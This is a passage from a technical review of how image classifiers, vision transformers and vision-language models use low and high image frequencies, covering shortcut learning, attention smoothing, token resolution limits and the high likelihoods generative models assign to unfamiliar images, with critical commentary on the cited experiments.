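Lin and colleagues saw a similar order in the gradient of the error with respect to the image. The strongest part of the gradient moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 passes and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 passes. They conclude that low frequencies contribute most to accuracy on new images and that the long period spent on high frequencies adds little. This conclusion is less well supported than the observation, because any network improves more slowly as it approaches its best score.

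Wang and colleagues ran their retraining experiment at four cutoffs to test how well each band predicts the label. Their ordinary network scored 85.6%.

| Cutoff (cycles per image) | Trained on waves up to the cutoff: training accuracy | Test accuracy on originals | Trained on waves beyond the cutoff: training accuracy | Test accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
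| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

The table's comparison is biased against the networks trained on high frequencies, because the original pictures resemble their training images far less than they resemble those of the other networks. The results therefore don't show that high frequencies are almost worthless.

A cutoff of 16 removes only the corners of the Fourier plane, which hold very little of a photograph's energy, yet accuracy is 8.5 points below the ordinary network's. Jo and Bengio used a slightly lower cutoff of 11 and lost only about one point in the same kind of test, but their network was much deeper and they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. The accuracy lost by training on filtered pictures therefore depends heavily on how the training is done.

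Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, also used the same filter for training and testing, but their networks had a different task: to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. They used a million pictures from each collection, so guessing would score 33%. They converted the pictures to greyscale and separated high from low frequencies with a hard cutoff at 40 cycles. The network given only high frequencies scored 79.2%, the one given only low frequencies scored 70.4%, and one given the unfiltered colour pictures scored 82.0%.

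This reverses the ranking in the CIFAR-10 table, but the task here is to identify which collection a picture came from, not to recognise objects. File compression and resizing leave fine traces that could identify a collection regardless of its objects. When Zeng and colleagues passed the pictures through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them and may suppress such traces, accuracy fell only to 77.4%, so the traces are probably not the main clue. Still, the result doesn't show that high frequencies are better than low ones for recognising objects.

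Lin and colleagues tested that question more directly. They built CIFAR-10 training pictures by combining the high frequencies of one picture with the low frequencies of a picture from another class, and labeled each combination with the class of the high-frequency picture. The low frequencies looked convincing but no longer predicted the label. A network trained on these combinations scored 64.2% on test pictures that contained only frequencies above 12 cycles, compared with 15.9% for the ordinary network.

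The finest waves in CIFAR-10 therefore hold enough information to identify most of the objects, and ordinary training leaves most of that information unused. But the new network scored only 9.5%, no better than guessing, on pictures that contained only the waves up to 12 cycles.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether strengthening high frequencies would be enough to make a network use them. They raised the high-frequency power of every CIFAR-10 image with learned filters. In one version, all classes shared the same filters, so the extra power was unrelated to the label, while in the other, each class had its own filters.

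With shared filters, accuracy on the waves beyond 12 cycles was 15.5%, compared with 27.2% for a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures. With separate filters, accuracy was 68.2%, as expected, because each class's filters leave a mark that reveals the label. In both versions the network's early training followed the new power spectrum, so the power of a wave affects when a network learns it. Whether the network goes on to use the wave depends on how well it predicts the label.

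### When the coarsest waves mislead

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that classifiers neglected high frequencies and that this hurt accuracy even on images like the training data. They studied tasks in which the class depends on surface texture rather than object shape, such as identifying tissue under a microscope, types of fabric, or ground cover such as leaves or grass.

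They applied a discrete cosine transform to each whole image, which gives a square grid of weights, with the coarsest pattern in one corner and finer ones further away. They deleted the grid's diagonals one after another, starting from the coarse corner, and trained a new network from scratch at each step. They filtered the training and test images identically, so no network was tested on a kind of image it hadn't been trained on.

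Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on texture tasks by up to 10%. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, went from 84% to 88% accuracy on the tissue pictures. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6%, only a little more than the variation between repeated runs. Deleting high frequencies had little effect on accuracy in any of the tasks until very few waves remained.

To see what an ordinary network had been using, Şirin and colleagues deleted one diagonal at a time from the test pictures only. On the ground pictures, the lowest diagonal accounted for 28% of accuracy. When they shrank the pictures from 224 to 56 pixels across, this rose to 47%. The networks relied on a few coarse patterns although finer ones predicted the class better. They call this a low-frequency shortcut and attribute it to background features such as shading and camera effects.

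"Low" has an unusually narrow meaning here. The best result on fabrics came from deleting 17 diagonals. A cosine pattern with index $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the picture, so this removes nothing faster than 8 cycles per image, or 0.036 cycles per pixel. Everything above that counts as higher frequency, including the whole range people use to recognise objects. Most of those useful "higher" frequencies fall below the cutoff that Wang and colleagues use to separate low from high.

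The lowest diagonal contains a single weight for each colour channel, proportional to that channel's average value. Deleting it removes the picture's overall brightness and tint. Şirin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the ground pictures with six training settings. Average accuracy was 69.0% with nothing removed, 76.0% without the lowest diagonal and 76.8% at best, with four diagonals removed. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from hiding the average colour. For this dataset at least, the shortcut depends more on the photograph's overall brightness and colour than on coarse shapes.

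They then added artificial fog, a mostly low-frequency disturbance, to the test pictures. Accuracy on the texture tasks fell by as much as 70%, and removing the lowest frequencies restored up to 40%. They applied the filter after the fog, so part of the gain comes from removing some of the fog. Blurring the test pictures gave mixed results because the retrained networks relied more on fine detail, which the blur damaged.

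Removing the lowest frequencies also helped networks recognize ordinary objects photographed in different surroundings. Networks trained on photographs with four kinds of background, such as grass or autumn scenes, and tested on a fifth did 8% better in one comparison and 4% better in another. Overall brightness may explain part of this gain too, since one of the backgrounds consists of dimly lit scenes.

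Results varied more among large pretrained models. Şirin and colleagues froze each model and trained a single layer on top of its features. On the ground pictures, removing the lowest frequencies raised the accuracy of DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, by up to 1.5%, and by up to 4% on disturbed pictures. The much larger DINOv3 kept its accuracy for the first few diagonals removed, then declined. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, lost accuracy sharply.

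Of two models trained on tissue images, Hibou-L held steady at about 90%, while CONCH, which also learned from text, scored 82% and dropped quickly. The small ResNet-50 trained from scratch on filtered images beat CONCH and came within two points of Hibou-L.

Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP and CONCH have a strong low-frequency bias, perhaps because captions describe objects broadly. But while they retrained the ResNet-50 on filtered pictures, they retrained only the added layer for these two models. A sharp drop in performance may therefore show that the frozen part can't process pictures without low frequencies, rather than that it had learned a shortcut.

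In all the texture tasks, the useful detail is the pattern of cells, threads or gravel, and the pictures often contain no objects with outlines. The results are good evidence that networks can overlook finer waves that would help them, but they don't show whether the same is true of object contours. Where the classes are objects with outlines, as in CIFAR-10, the gain almost disappears.

Şirin and colleagues say that their CIFAR-10 results agree with those of Jo and Bengio, but they give the earlier cutoff as 4.25 cycles, which is the value for house numbers. Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 cutoff was 11 cycles. Şirin and colleagues equate 4.25 cycles with the first 8 diagonals, so 11 cycles corresponds to about 22. The 18-point loss that Jo and Bengio measured therefore comes from much finer waves than Şirin and colleagues assume.

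### Whichever band separates the classes

Networks can both neglect high frequencies and depend on them because they first learn whatever tells the classes apart most easily. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Wang and colleagues discussed above, tested this idea in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They divided the Fourier plane into four bands and created artificial 32-pixel pictures in four classes. One class contained waves from a single band. Two others contained waves from the remaining three bands, and one of these also carried a fixed marker pattern. The fourth class used all the bands.

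They made four such datasets, each with a different band standing alone, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. In the first 500 training steps, the network generally recognised the single-band class best and the class with the marker second best, even when the single band was the highest in frequency.

They conclude that a network can learn high frequencies early if those separate the classes best. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because when a class contains only the highest band, its images are also the only ones without low frequencies. A network that used only low frequencies could recognise the class by their absence. The experiment does show that the network learns the easiest class first, whatever frequencies that class contains.

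For real photographs, they compared the average spectra of ten ImageNet classes. Zebra photographs had more power than the other classes at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird photographs had less power at almost every frequency. Early in training, the network's "zebra" predictions were correct more often than its predictions of other classes, and it correctly identified a larger share of hummingbirds than of other classes.

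They next looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of waves that are enough for a network to identify a class. They deleted one wave at a time from the pictures of a class, measured how much the network's error grew, and selected the 5% of waves with the largest effect. Then they filtered all the test pictures to keep only those waves. They used two rates to judge whether the network had a shortcut: the share of the class's own pictures that it still recognised, and the share of other pictures that it now assigned to that class.

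A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras from the zebra waves, but it also labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras, compared with 0.2% when the pictures were unfiltered. For container ships, the recognition and false-positive rates on filtered pictures were 54% and 19%. The network also confidently labelled a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

This fits the low shape bias of most networks, which tend to classify by texture when a picture's shape and texture conflict. Geirhos et al. (2018) found that the same network design could learn to rely on shape when trained on different pictures, so the preference for texture came largely from the data.

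Changing the pictures doesn't stop networks from taking shortcuts, however. When Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on copies of the pictures with the textures replaced, the zebra shortcut disappeared but a new one for Siamese cats appeared. Given only the Siamese-cat waves, the network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats but also labelled 55% of all other pictures as Siamese cats.

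### When a shortcut helps

A shortcut is harmful only where the pattern it relies on stops predicting the class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built a test set of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renderings in which each class resembled one from training. Horses stood in for zebras because they have a similar shape but no stripes. The ordinary ResNet-18 assigned only 3% of the horses to the zebra class, while the average share of images assigned to the matching class was 37% across the ten classes.

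They interpret this as harm caused by the stripe shortcut. But a horse isn't a zebra, so a network that doesn't classify it as one may be right. The test shows that the network relied on stripes, but not whether that was a mistake.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, instead used standard test sets and networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Testing each wave separately would have taken an estimated 8,500 hours on one processor and could have missed waves that matter only together, so they searched in stages. The search samples many random sets of large patches of the Fourier plane, keeps the sets that give the lowest error for a class, and then repeats the process with smaller patches inside them. The final set contains about 5% of the waves, and the whole search took 220 hours.

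On the ten-class task, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two for the earlier method. The network recognised 88% of airliners from the waves the new search chose, compared with 8% from those the earlier method chose.

They then split the ImageNet classes into those with a shortcut and those without, and compared accuracy on each test set. The pattern was broadly the same across four networks, two convolutional and two with transformer layers.

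| Test pictures | Classes with a shortcut, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | More accurate |
| Photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects | More accurate |
| Photographs altered by a simple adversarial attack | More accurate |
| Hand-drawn sketches | About equally accurate |
| Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions | Less accurate |

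Classes with a shortcut were also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures and may simply be easier, so their lead on the first three test sets doesn't prove that shortcuts cause robustness. The way their lead changes between test sets is more informative. Noise, weather effects and small attacks leave most of an object's texture in place, while sketches and renditions remove or replace it. The lead disappears on sketches and becomes a deficit on renditions, as expected if these classes rely on texture.

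They count a class as having a shortcut if the network recognises enough of its filtered pictures, but they don't check how many pictures from other classes the network also assigns to it. In the strongest case, "window screen", a ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the pictures from the chosen waves and only 66% from the full pictures. A picture with only a few waves left is made of regular stripes, so the network might classify almost any picture filtered this way as a window screen.

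CCT, a compact transformer, had the most shortcut classes of the four networks and was also the most robust. It scored about the same as ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures (80.6% against 80.1%) but higher on the noisy, blurred and weather-damaged ones (57.7% against 48.9%). Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that shortcuts help when they don't stop a network from learning other features. The two networks also differ in design, so this comparison can't separate the effect of shortcuts from that of design.

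## Do transformers and vision-language models lose fine detail?

Many researchers conclude that transformers, the design behind most recent vision models, lose fine detail, but they often confuse feature-map frequency with image frequency. They reason that transformers rely on attention, which computes weighted averages, and that averaging smooths out differences.

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens, arranged like their patches, form a feature map. Feature-map frequency is how rapidly the numbers change from one token to the next. With 16-pixel patches, a 224×224-pixel picture gives a 14×14 feature map. The fastest possible pattern, which alternates from token to token, therefore completes only 7 cycles across the picture, which is low by the standards of most papers on image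 frequency.

An image full of fine detail can also produce a nearly uniform feature map. Uniform gravel gives nearly the same token everywhere, because each token encodes the same texture. A chequerboard of 16-pixel squares contains much less fine detail, but its tokens alternate at the highest frequency the feature map can represent.

### Attention as an average

For each token $i$, the network computes a score $s_{ij}$ against every token $j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$, and the output $y_i$ is the weighted sum of the tokens' values $v_j$:

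$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, so each output is an average. It can't exceed the largest value or fall below the smallest.

Suppose four tokens have the values 4, 0, 4, 0. If each token scores 0.69 against itself and 0 against the others, its weight is 0.4 on itself and 0.2 on each of the others. A token with the value 4 then becomes 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × (0 + 4 + 0) = 2.4. The table shows the results of this and some related operations.

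| Operation | Result | Mean | Swing around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention once | 2.4, 1.6, 2.4, 1.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Attention twice | 2.08, 1.92, 2.08, 1.92 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Attention with equal weights | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Input plus attention output | 6.4, 1.6, 6.4, 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Input minus attention output | 1.6, −1.6, 1.6, −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) developed a general theory of this smoothing to explain why vision transformers soon stop improving with added depth. They argued that attention is a low-pass filter over tokens, so a deep enough stack leaves only their mean. This effect comes from the calculation inside each layer, whereas spectral bias is the tendency of training to fit low frequencies first.

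Wi, Choi and Park (2025) proved in *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* that applying the same softmax attention matrix repeatedly makes the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency content in the feature map tend to zero. A real transformer computes new attention weights in every layer, so the theorem describes a simplified case.

*Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (Chen, Gu and Fu, 2025) treats each token's attention weights as a filter that weakens every frequency except zero, and multiplies the filters of successive layers together. That multiplication is exact only if all tokens use the same filter, shifted to their own positions, but attention allows each token a different filter. It can therefore turn a slow pattern, such as the single cycle 0, 0, 4, 4, into nearly 0, 4, 0, 4, the fastest pattern possible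 across four tokens. This happens if the two middle tokens give nearly all their weight to each other and the outer two keep their own values.

Attention therefore tends to smooth, but how much depends on the weights. If a token's score with itself rises from 0.69 to 5, its weight on itself rises to 0.98, and one round of attention reduces the swing in the table only from 2 to 1.95.

### What the other layers change

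A transformer also has skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In the four-token example, adding the input increases the swing from 2 to 2.4 but doubles the mean, so the swing still shrinks relative to the mean. Between attention layers, the same small nonlinear network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that skip connections and MLPs slow the loss of high frequencies but can't reverse it, because they amplify low and high frequencies alike.

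*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) tracked the relative amplitude of the highest feature-map frequency through a vision transformer as it processed ImageNet images. Attention layers almost always lowered this amplitude, and MLPs raised it. The increase is plausible because an MLP's nonlinear step can create new frequencies.

In some classifiers, the net effect is still smoothing. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2025) found that the relative amplitude of high frequencies in the feature maps fell with depth, though slowly in the early layers, where tokens give most of their weight to their neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that 12 attention layers stacked without other components removed almost all high frequencies. In DeiT, a complete vision transformer, the average cosine similarity between patch tokens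 reached 0.70 by layer 11, where 1 would mean identical tokens. The tokens had therefore become more alike without collapsing to the mean.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether high frequencies matter for accuracy. They added random noise to either a "high-frequency" or a "low-frequency" quarter of the tokens, and noise in the high-frequency tokens did more harm. But they ranked the tokens by the average attention each received after subtracting $1/n$ from every attention weight, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking, so their high-frequency tokens are the ones that receive the most attention. Noise in those tokens would do more damage whatever their frequency.

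### Image frequencies in transformer classifiers

Tests on filtered photographs show directly which image frequencies a network relies on. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used such tests to compare a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, with a convolutional ResNet. ViT-B was more accurate when only low frequencies remained. Three later transformers with convolution-like steps or feature maps at several scales matched ViT-B on low frequencies and beat it on high ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that convolutional networks depend more on high frequencies than vision transformers do.

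Bai and colleagues suggest that repeated smoothing by attention may explain the difference. This is possible, but their tests don't establish it. Smoothing between tokens need not remove the texture that each token records. Transformers also differ from convolutional networks in how they first divide the image, and often in how they are trained.

Park and Kim associate low image frequencies with shape and high ones with texture, which conflicts with Cai and Li's view of contours.

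### Which frequencies can a program read from each layer?

Kitessa and Zhao trained a linear model to predict the share of a picture's energy in each of their 12 rings of image frequency from the internal features of DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP. They used 10,000 pictures and held back a fifth for testing. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true shares for ImageNet pictures, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

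| Model | After cutting into patches | Middle layer | Last layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large, 14-pixel patches | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, base, 32-pixel patches | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The middle layers had the highest correlation in every frequency ring. The correlation fell by roughly the same amount in all rings between those layers and the last one, whereas a stack of low-pass filters would have lowered it most in the high-frequency rings.

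The low scores at the start don't show that the patches lack information, because the features at that stage are an average of linear sums of pixels. Energy depends on squared values, which a linear model can't compute from that average. The early transformer layers probably make the information easier to read.

The final step differs between the models. CLIP shortens its list of features to compare them with text, and this loses no more information than a random projection to the same length. DINOv2 outputs a class token, an extra token that summarises the whole picture. Kitessa and Zhao found that this token held less readable information in every frequency ring than the average of the patch tokens in the same layer. The loss was about twice as large at low to middle frequencies as at high ones, whereas a low-pass filter would lose more at high frequencies.

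A ring's share of the energy measures how much fine detail a picture contains, but not where that detail is, so a feature list could predict all 12 shares without locating any edges.

### The limits of a visual token

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into visual tokens, and a language model uses them to answer questions about it. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured how much detail reaches the language model in Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8's encoder cuts the picture into 16-pixel patches, passes them through a transformer and merges each 2-by-2 group into one token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. The Nyquist limit is therefore 16 cycles per token.

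The AllSpark Team trained linear decoders on 2,560 image regions to reconstruct the pixels at each frequency, then tested them on 512 others. They defined the cutoff as the frequency at which the reconstruction explained half the variation in the pixels. After the first step, which turns patches into tokens, the cutoff was at the limit of 16 cycles per token. It was 8.63 for the merging step on its own and 0.77 for the full encoder. The encoder's cutoff equals one cycle every 41.6 pixels, or 0.024 cycles per pixel, which is well below any common definition of high image frequency.

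They also tested the encoder on pairs of striped patterns with light and dark swapped. At 2 cycles per token, the distance between the two patterns' features fell from 1.42 after the first step to 0.07 at the end, so the final tokens barely distinguish a pattern from its reverse.

This could mean that the encoder lost the stripes, or that it records that an area has fine stripes but not exactly where the light and dark ones fall. A linear decoder needs those positions to rebuild the pixels, but a person doesn't need them to describe a shirt.

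A counting test supports the second reading. The AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip covered by 10 tokens. A simple linear classifier read the correct count from the final tokens every time, even with 20 shapes, or two per token. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% of the time when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes than tokens. The tokens still held the count, but the language model couldn't extract it. (The strips contained only seven different counts of clear shapes, so the classifier's task was much easier than counting objects in a photograph.)

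Enlarging a picture spreads each detail over more tokens, though it adds no information. In one photograph, a shoe with four white stripes was 63 pixels wide, and the model counted three stripes. When the photograph was enlarged to four times its width and height, the frequency of the stripes fell from about 2 cycles per token to 0.5, and the model counted four.

The AllSpark Team therefore resize each picture according to its spectrum. They find the frequency below which 90% of its energy lies, ignoring average brightness, and choose the scale that brings that frequency down to the encoder's cutoff. If the frequency is 0.05 cycles per pixel, the scale is 32 × 0.05 / 0.77, or about 2.1. A cap on the number of tokens limits the enlargement.

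Across 29 tests and four vision-language models, resizing raised average accuracy by 0.73 to 2.66 percentage points. The largest average gain was for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next:

| Pictures | Detail-heavy tests | Other tests | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 74.6% | 69.9% | 1,389 |
| Always enlarged to about 4,096 visual tokens | 78.4% | 69.7% | 5,575 |
| Resized by spectrum | 78.5% | 70.7% | 3,352 |

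The detail-heavy group covers charts, text, counting, mathematics and spatial tasks, and the other group covers medical, general and world knowledge. Enlarging every picture helped the detail-heavy tests as much as resizing by spectrum did, so the benefit there comes from having more tokens. The spectrum is mainly useful for identifying pictures that don't need the extra tokens.

### Filtering the tokens inside a language model

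Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, removed high feature-map frequencies from visual tokens inside the language model. They built some models in which visual tokens join the text as ordinary input, so every layer updates them, and others that feed image features separately into the language model's layers. All the models used the same image encoder and training recipe.

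In the models with ordinary visual tokens, the share of high frequencies in the feature maps grew through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. The share was higher for documents and charts than for everyday photographs. The layers where it grew also use softmax attention, so a low-pass filter isn't a good description of the whole network.

The researchers then arranged the tokens on their original grid and removed feature-map frequencies above 90% of the maximum, in one quarter of the language model's layers at a time. Accuracy fell most on text and chart tasks, especially when the filter was applied to the middle layers. It fell less on vision-centred tasks and hardly changed on general-knowledge tasks. Models that received image features separately lost much less accuracy.

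This test changes the representation directly, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the filtered tokens were unlike any in the models' training. The filter had only a small effect on general-knowledge questions, which suggests that it didn't simply break the models, though those questions may depend less on the image.

### Faint patterns and contrast

Tests of faint patterns give a different result. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models 256-pixel images of noise limited to one band of image frequencies and asked whether there was a pattern. They varied the contrast and defined a model's sensitivity as the inverse of the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time.

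People are most sensitive at 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle, which is 16 to 24 cycles across these images. Most of the models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. Correlation with the human sensitivity curve ranged from 0.31 for one Qwen2.5-VL model to 0.86 for a smaller model in the same family.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the question, which the researchers varied in 25 ways. A model that tends to say "yes" would also appear sensitive to very faint patterns, so the curves partly reflect how a model tends to answer.

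For two of the models, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared the curves with accuracy at sorting photographs into ten easily distinguished classes. They removed or added noise to one frequency band at a time, keeping the total pixel distortion the same for every band. Accuracy fell most in the bands where the model was most sensitive. This makes the curves more credible, but the test covered only two models from one family.

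### Remedies and their gains

Wang, Zheng and colleagues proposed two ways to counter smoothing. AttnScale strengthens the part of the attention matrix that differs from plain averaging, and FeatScale amplifies the high frequencies in the feature map.

Chen and colleagues go further by subtracting each attention filter from one that passes everything unchanged. This removes the mean and keeps most of the swing, as the last row of the four-token table shows. Their network mixes the smoothing filter and its opposite in proportions that vary across the picture, then adjusts each frequency band of the feature map separately. The results table gives their scores for segmentation (average overlap between predicted and true regions) and object detection (average precision), where higher is better.

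| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | Segmentation | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 37.4 | 39.8 |
| DeiT3-L | Segmentation | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| Mask DINO | Detection | 45.5 | 47.1 |

On DeiT-T, AttnScale reached 36.8 and FeatScale 37.0, so the newer method roughly doubled their gains. Large models gained much less. DeiT3-L, which has about 50 times as many parameters as DeiT-T, gained 0.6 points. Larger models may already preserve enough variation between tokens, or may have less room to improve.

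In *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers*, Liu, Zhang and Yang (2026) study networks whose units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses to save energy. These networks usually omit softmax. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing worse, because softmax allows sharp weights that preserve differences between tokens. Their version of attention computes two results and subtracts one from the other, much as an edge detector subtracts neighbouring pixels.

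Part of their theory concerns frequency over time, not across the image. They prove that a spiking unit is a low-pass filter because it keeps a running average of its input over time steps. A still photograph doesn't change between time steps, so this proof doesn't explain a loss of edges.

Their best evidence is a test on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in 100 classes. They trained a spiking transformer with and without the new attention and tested both versions on filtered pictures.

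| Test pictures | Original attention | New attention | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 81.15% | 82.34% | 1.19 |
| Low frequencies only | 77.12% | 77.18% | 0.06 |
| High frequencies only | 68.45% | 74.80% | 6.35 |

The new attention didn't help on the low-frequency pictures, so the improvement seems to come from better use of high image frequencies rather than from a better design in general. Liu and colleagues don't give the cutoff, but "high" probably includes much of the middle range. Their original network still classified 68% of the high-frequency pictures correctly, whereas the CIFAR-10 network that Lin and colleagues tested got only 16% right with a cutoff of 12 cycles.

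The new attention also raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 to 1.0 points in the models tested, and segmentation scores by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

### Large outlines and small print

For vision-language models, the loss mainly affects text and small detail. At Qwen3.8's cutoff of one cycle per 41.6 pixels, an object 400 pixels wide spans nearly ten cycles, enough to draw a recognisable outline, while the striped shoe, at 63 pixels, spans one and a half. Enlarging pictures helped most, and filtering tokens hurt most, where the answer depends on small marks.

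The cutoff isn't a hard limit, even for text. If reading a letter takes about three cycles, as masking experiments with people suggest, a letter would have to be 125 pixels wide to stay below the cutoff. Chart labels are far smaller than that, yet Qwen3.8-Flash-Next correctly answered 95.5% of descriptive questions about scientific charts at their original size.

The main evidence that object structure suffers too comes from segmentation. A segmentation network needs neighbouring tokens to differ at object boundaries, and smoothing between tokens blurs that difference. The gains Chen and colleagues reported fit this explanation, and their network gave more weight to the opposite of smoothing along object edges. But the overlap score covers whole regions, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from sharper boundaries or better recognition of what lies inside them.

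## Does a high-frequency input channel help a model recognise unfamiliar images?

A detector for unfamiliar images gives each image a score and rejects those whose scores pass a threshold. To test a detector, researchers train a model on one dataset, then score held-out images from that dataset together with images from another. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to rate unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones.

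For a generative model, the natural score is the likelihood, but in practice this score often has an AUROC close to zero.

### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a model that converts an image into random-looking numbers through reversible steps. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value in an image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

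| Glow trained on | Held-out images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the first gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A uniform grey image needed 0.59 bits per dimension, while random noise needed 15.77.

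The same reversal appeared in a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Averaging five Glow models didn't remove it. A model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 pictures lower likelihoods than house numbers, so the reversal occurs in only one direction.

Cai and Li cite Nalisnick and colleagues for the claim that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to CIFAR-10 images. That paper compared MNIST only with images of clothing, but Cai and Li's own measurements support the claim. With plain likelihood as the score, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against MNIST was 0.001 for Glow and 0.000 for both the VAE and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

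Nalisnick and colleagues explained part of the reversal by how much the datasets vary. If two datasets have the same average image, the gap between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\{H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where $p^*$ is the training data, $q$ the unfamiliar data, $\Sigma$ the covariance of each and $H$ the curvature of the model's log-likelihood at the average image. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the dataset that varies less gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in every colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the likelihood of both datasets simply by making the pictures greyer.

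A high likelihood also doesn't mean that the model would often produce such an image. In a bell curve over 3,072 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly every random sample lies about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up from the same group, applies this to images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The paper proposes testing whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, not whether it is high. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar explanation and argues that the model may be well calibrated even though the likelihood test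 fails.

### Background, simplicity and neighbouring pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attributed the reversal to the background. In their PixelCNN++ trained on clothing images, the likelihood of an image correlated at 0.85 with its number of black pixels. Images of digits have more black background than images of clothes, and black pixels are easy to predict.

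They assumed that an image consists of a background part and a semantic part, whose likelihoods multiply. To cancel the background, they trained a second model on pictures in which they had replaced some of the pixels at random, typically 10–20% of them. This damages the objects but keeps general background statistics. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_{\theta}(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

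where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues did use other unfamiliar datasets to choose the amount of damage.

Cai and Li build on this result but equate the background with low image frequencies, whereas a black border is easy for a model to predict because it contains no fine detail.

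The ratio doesn't always help. *Resultant* (2024) derives its gain over plain likelihood as

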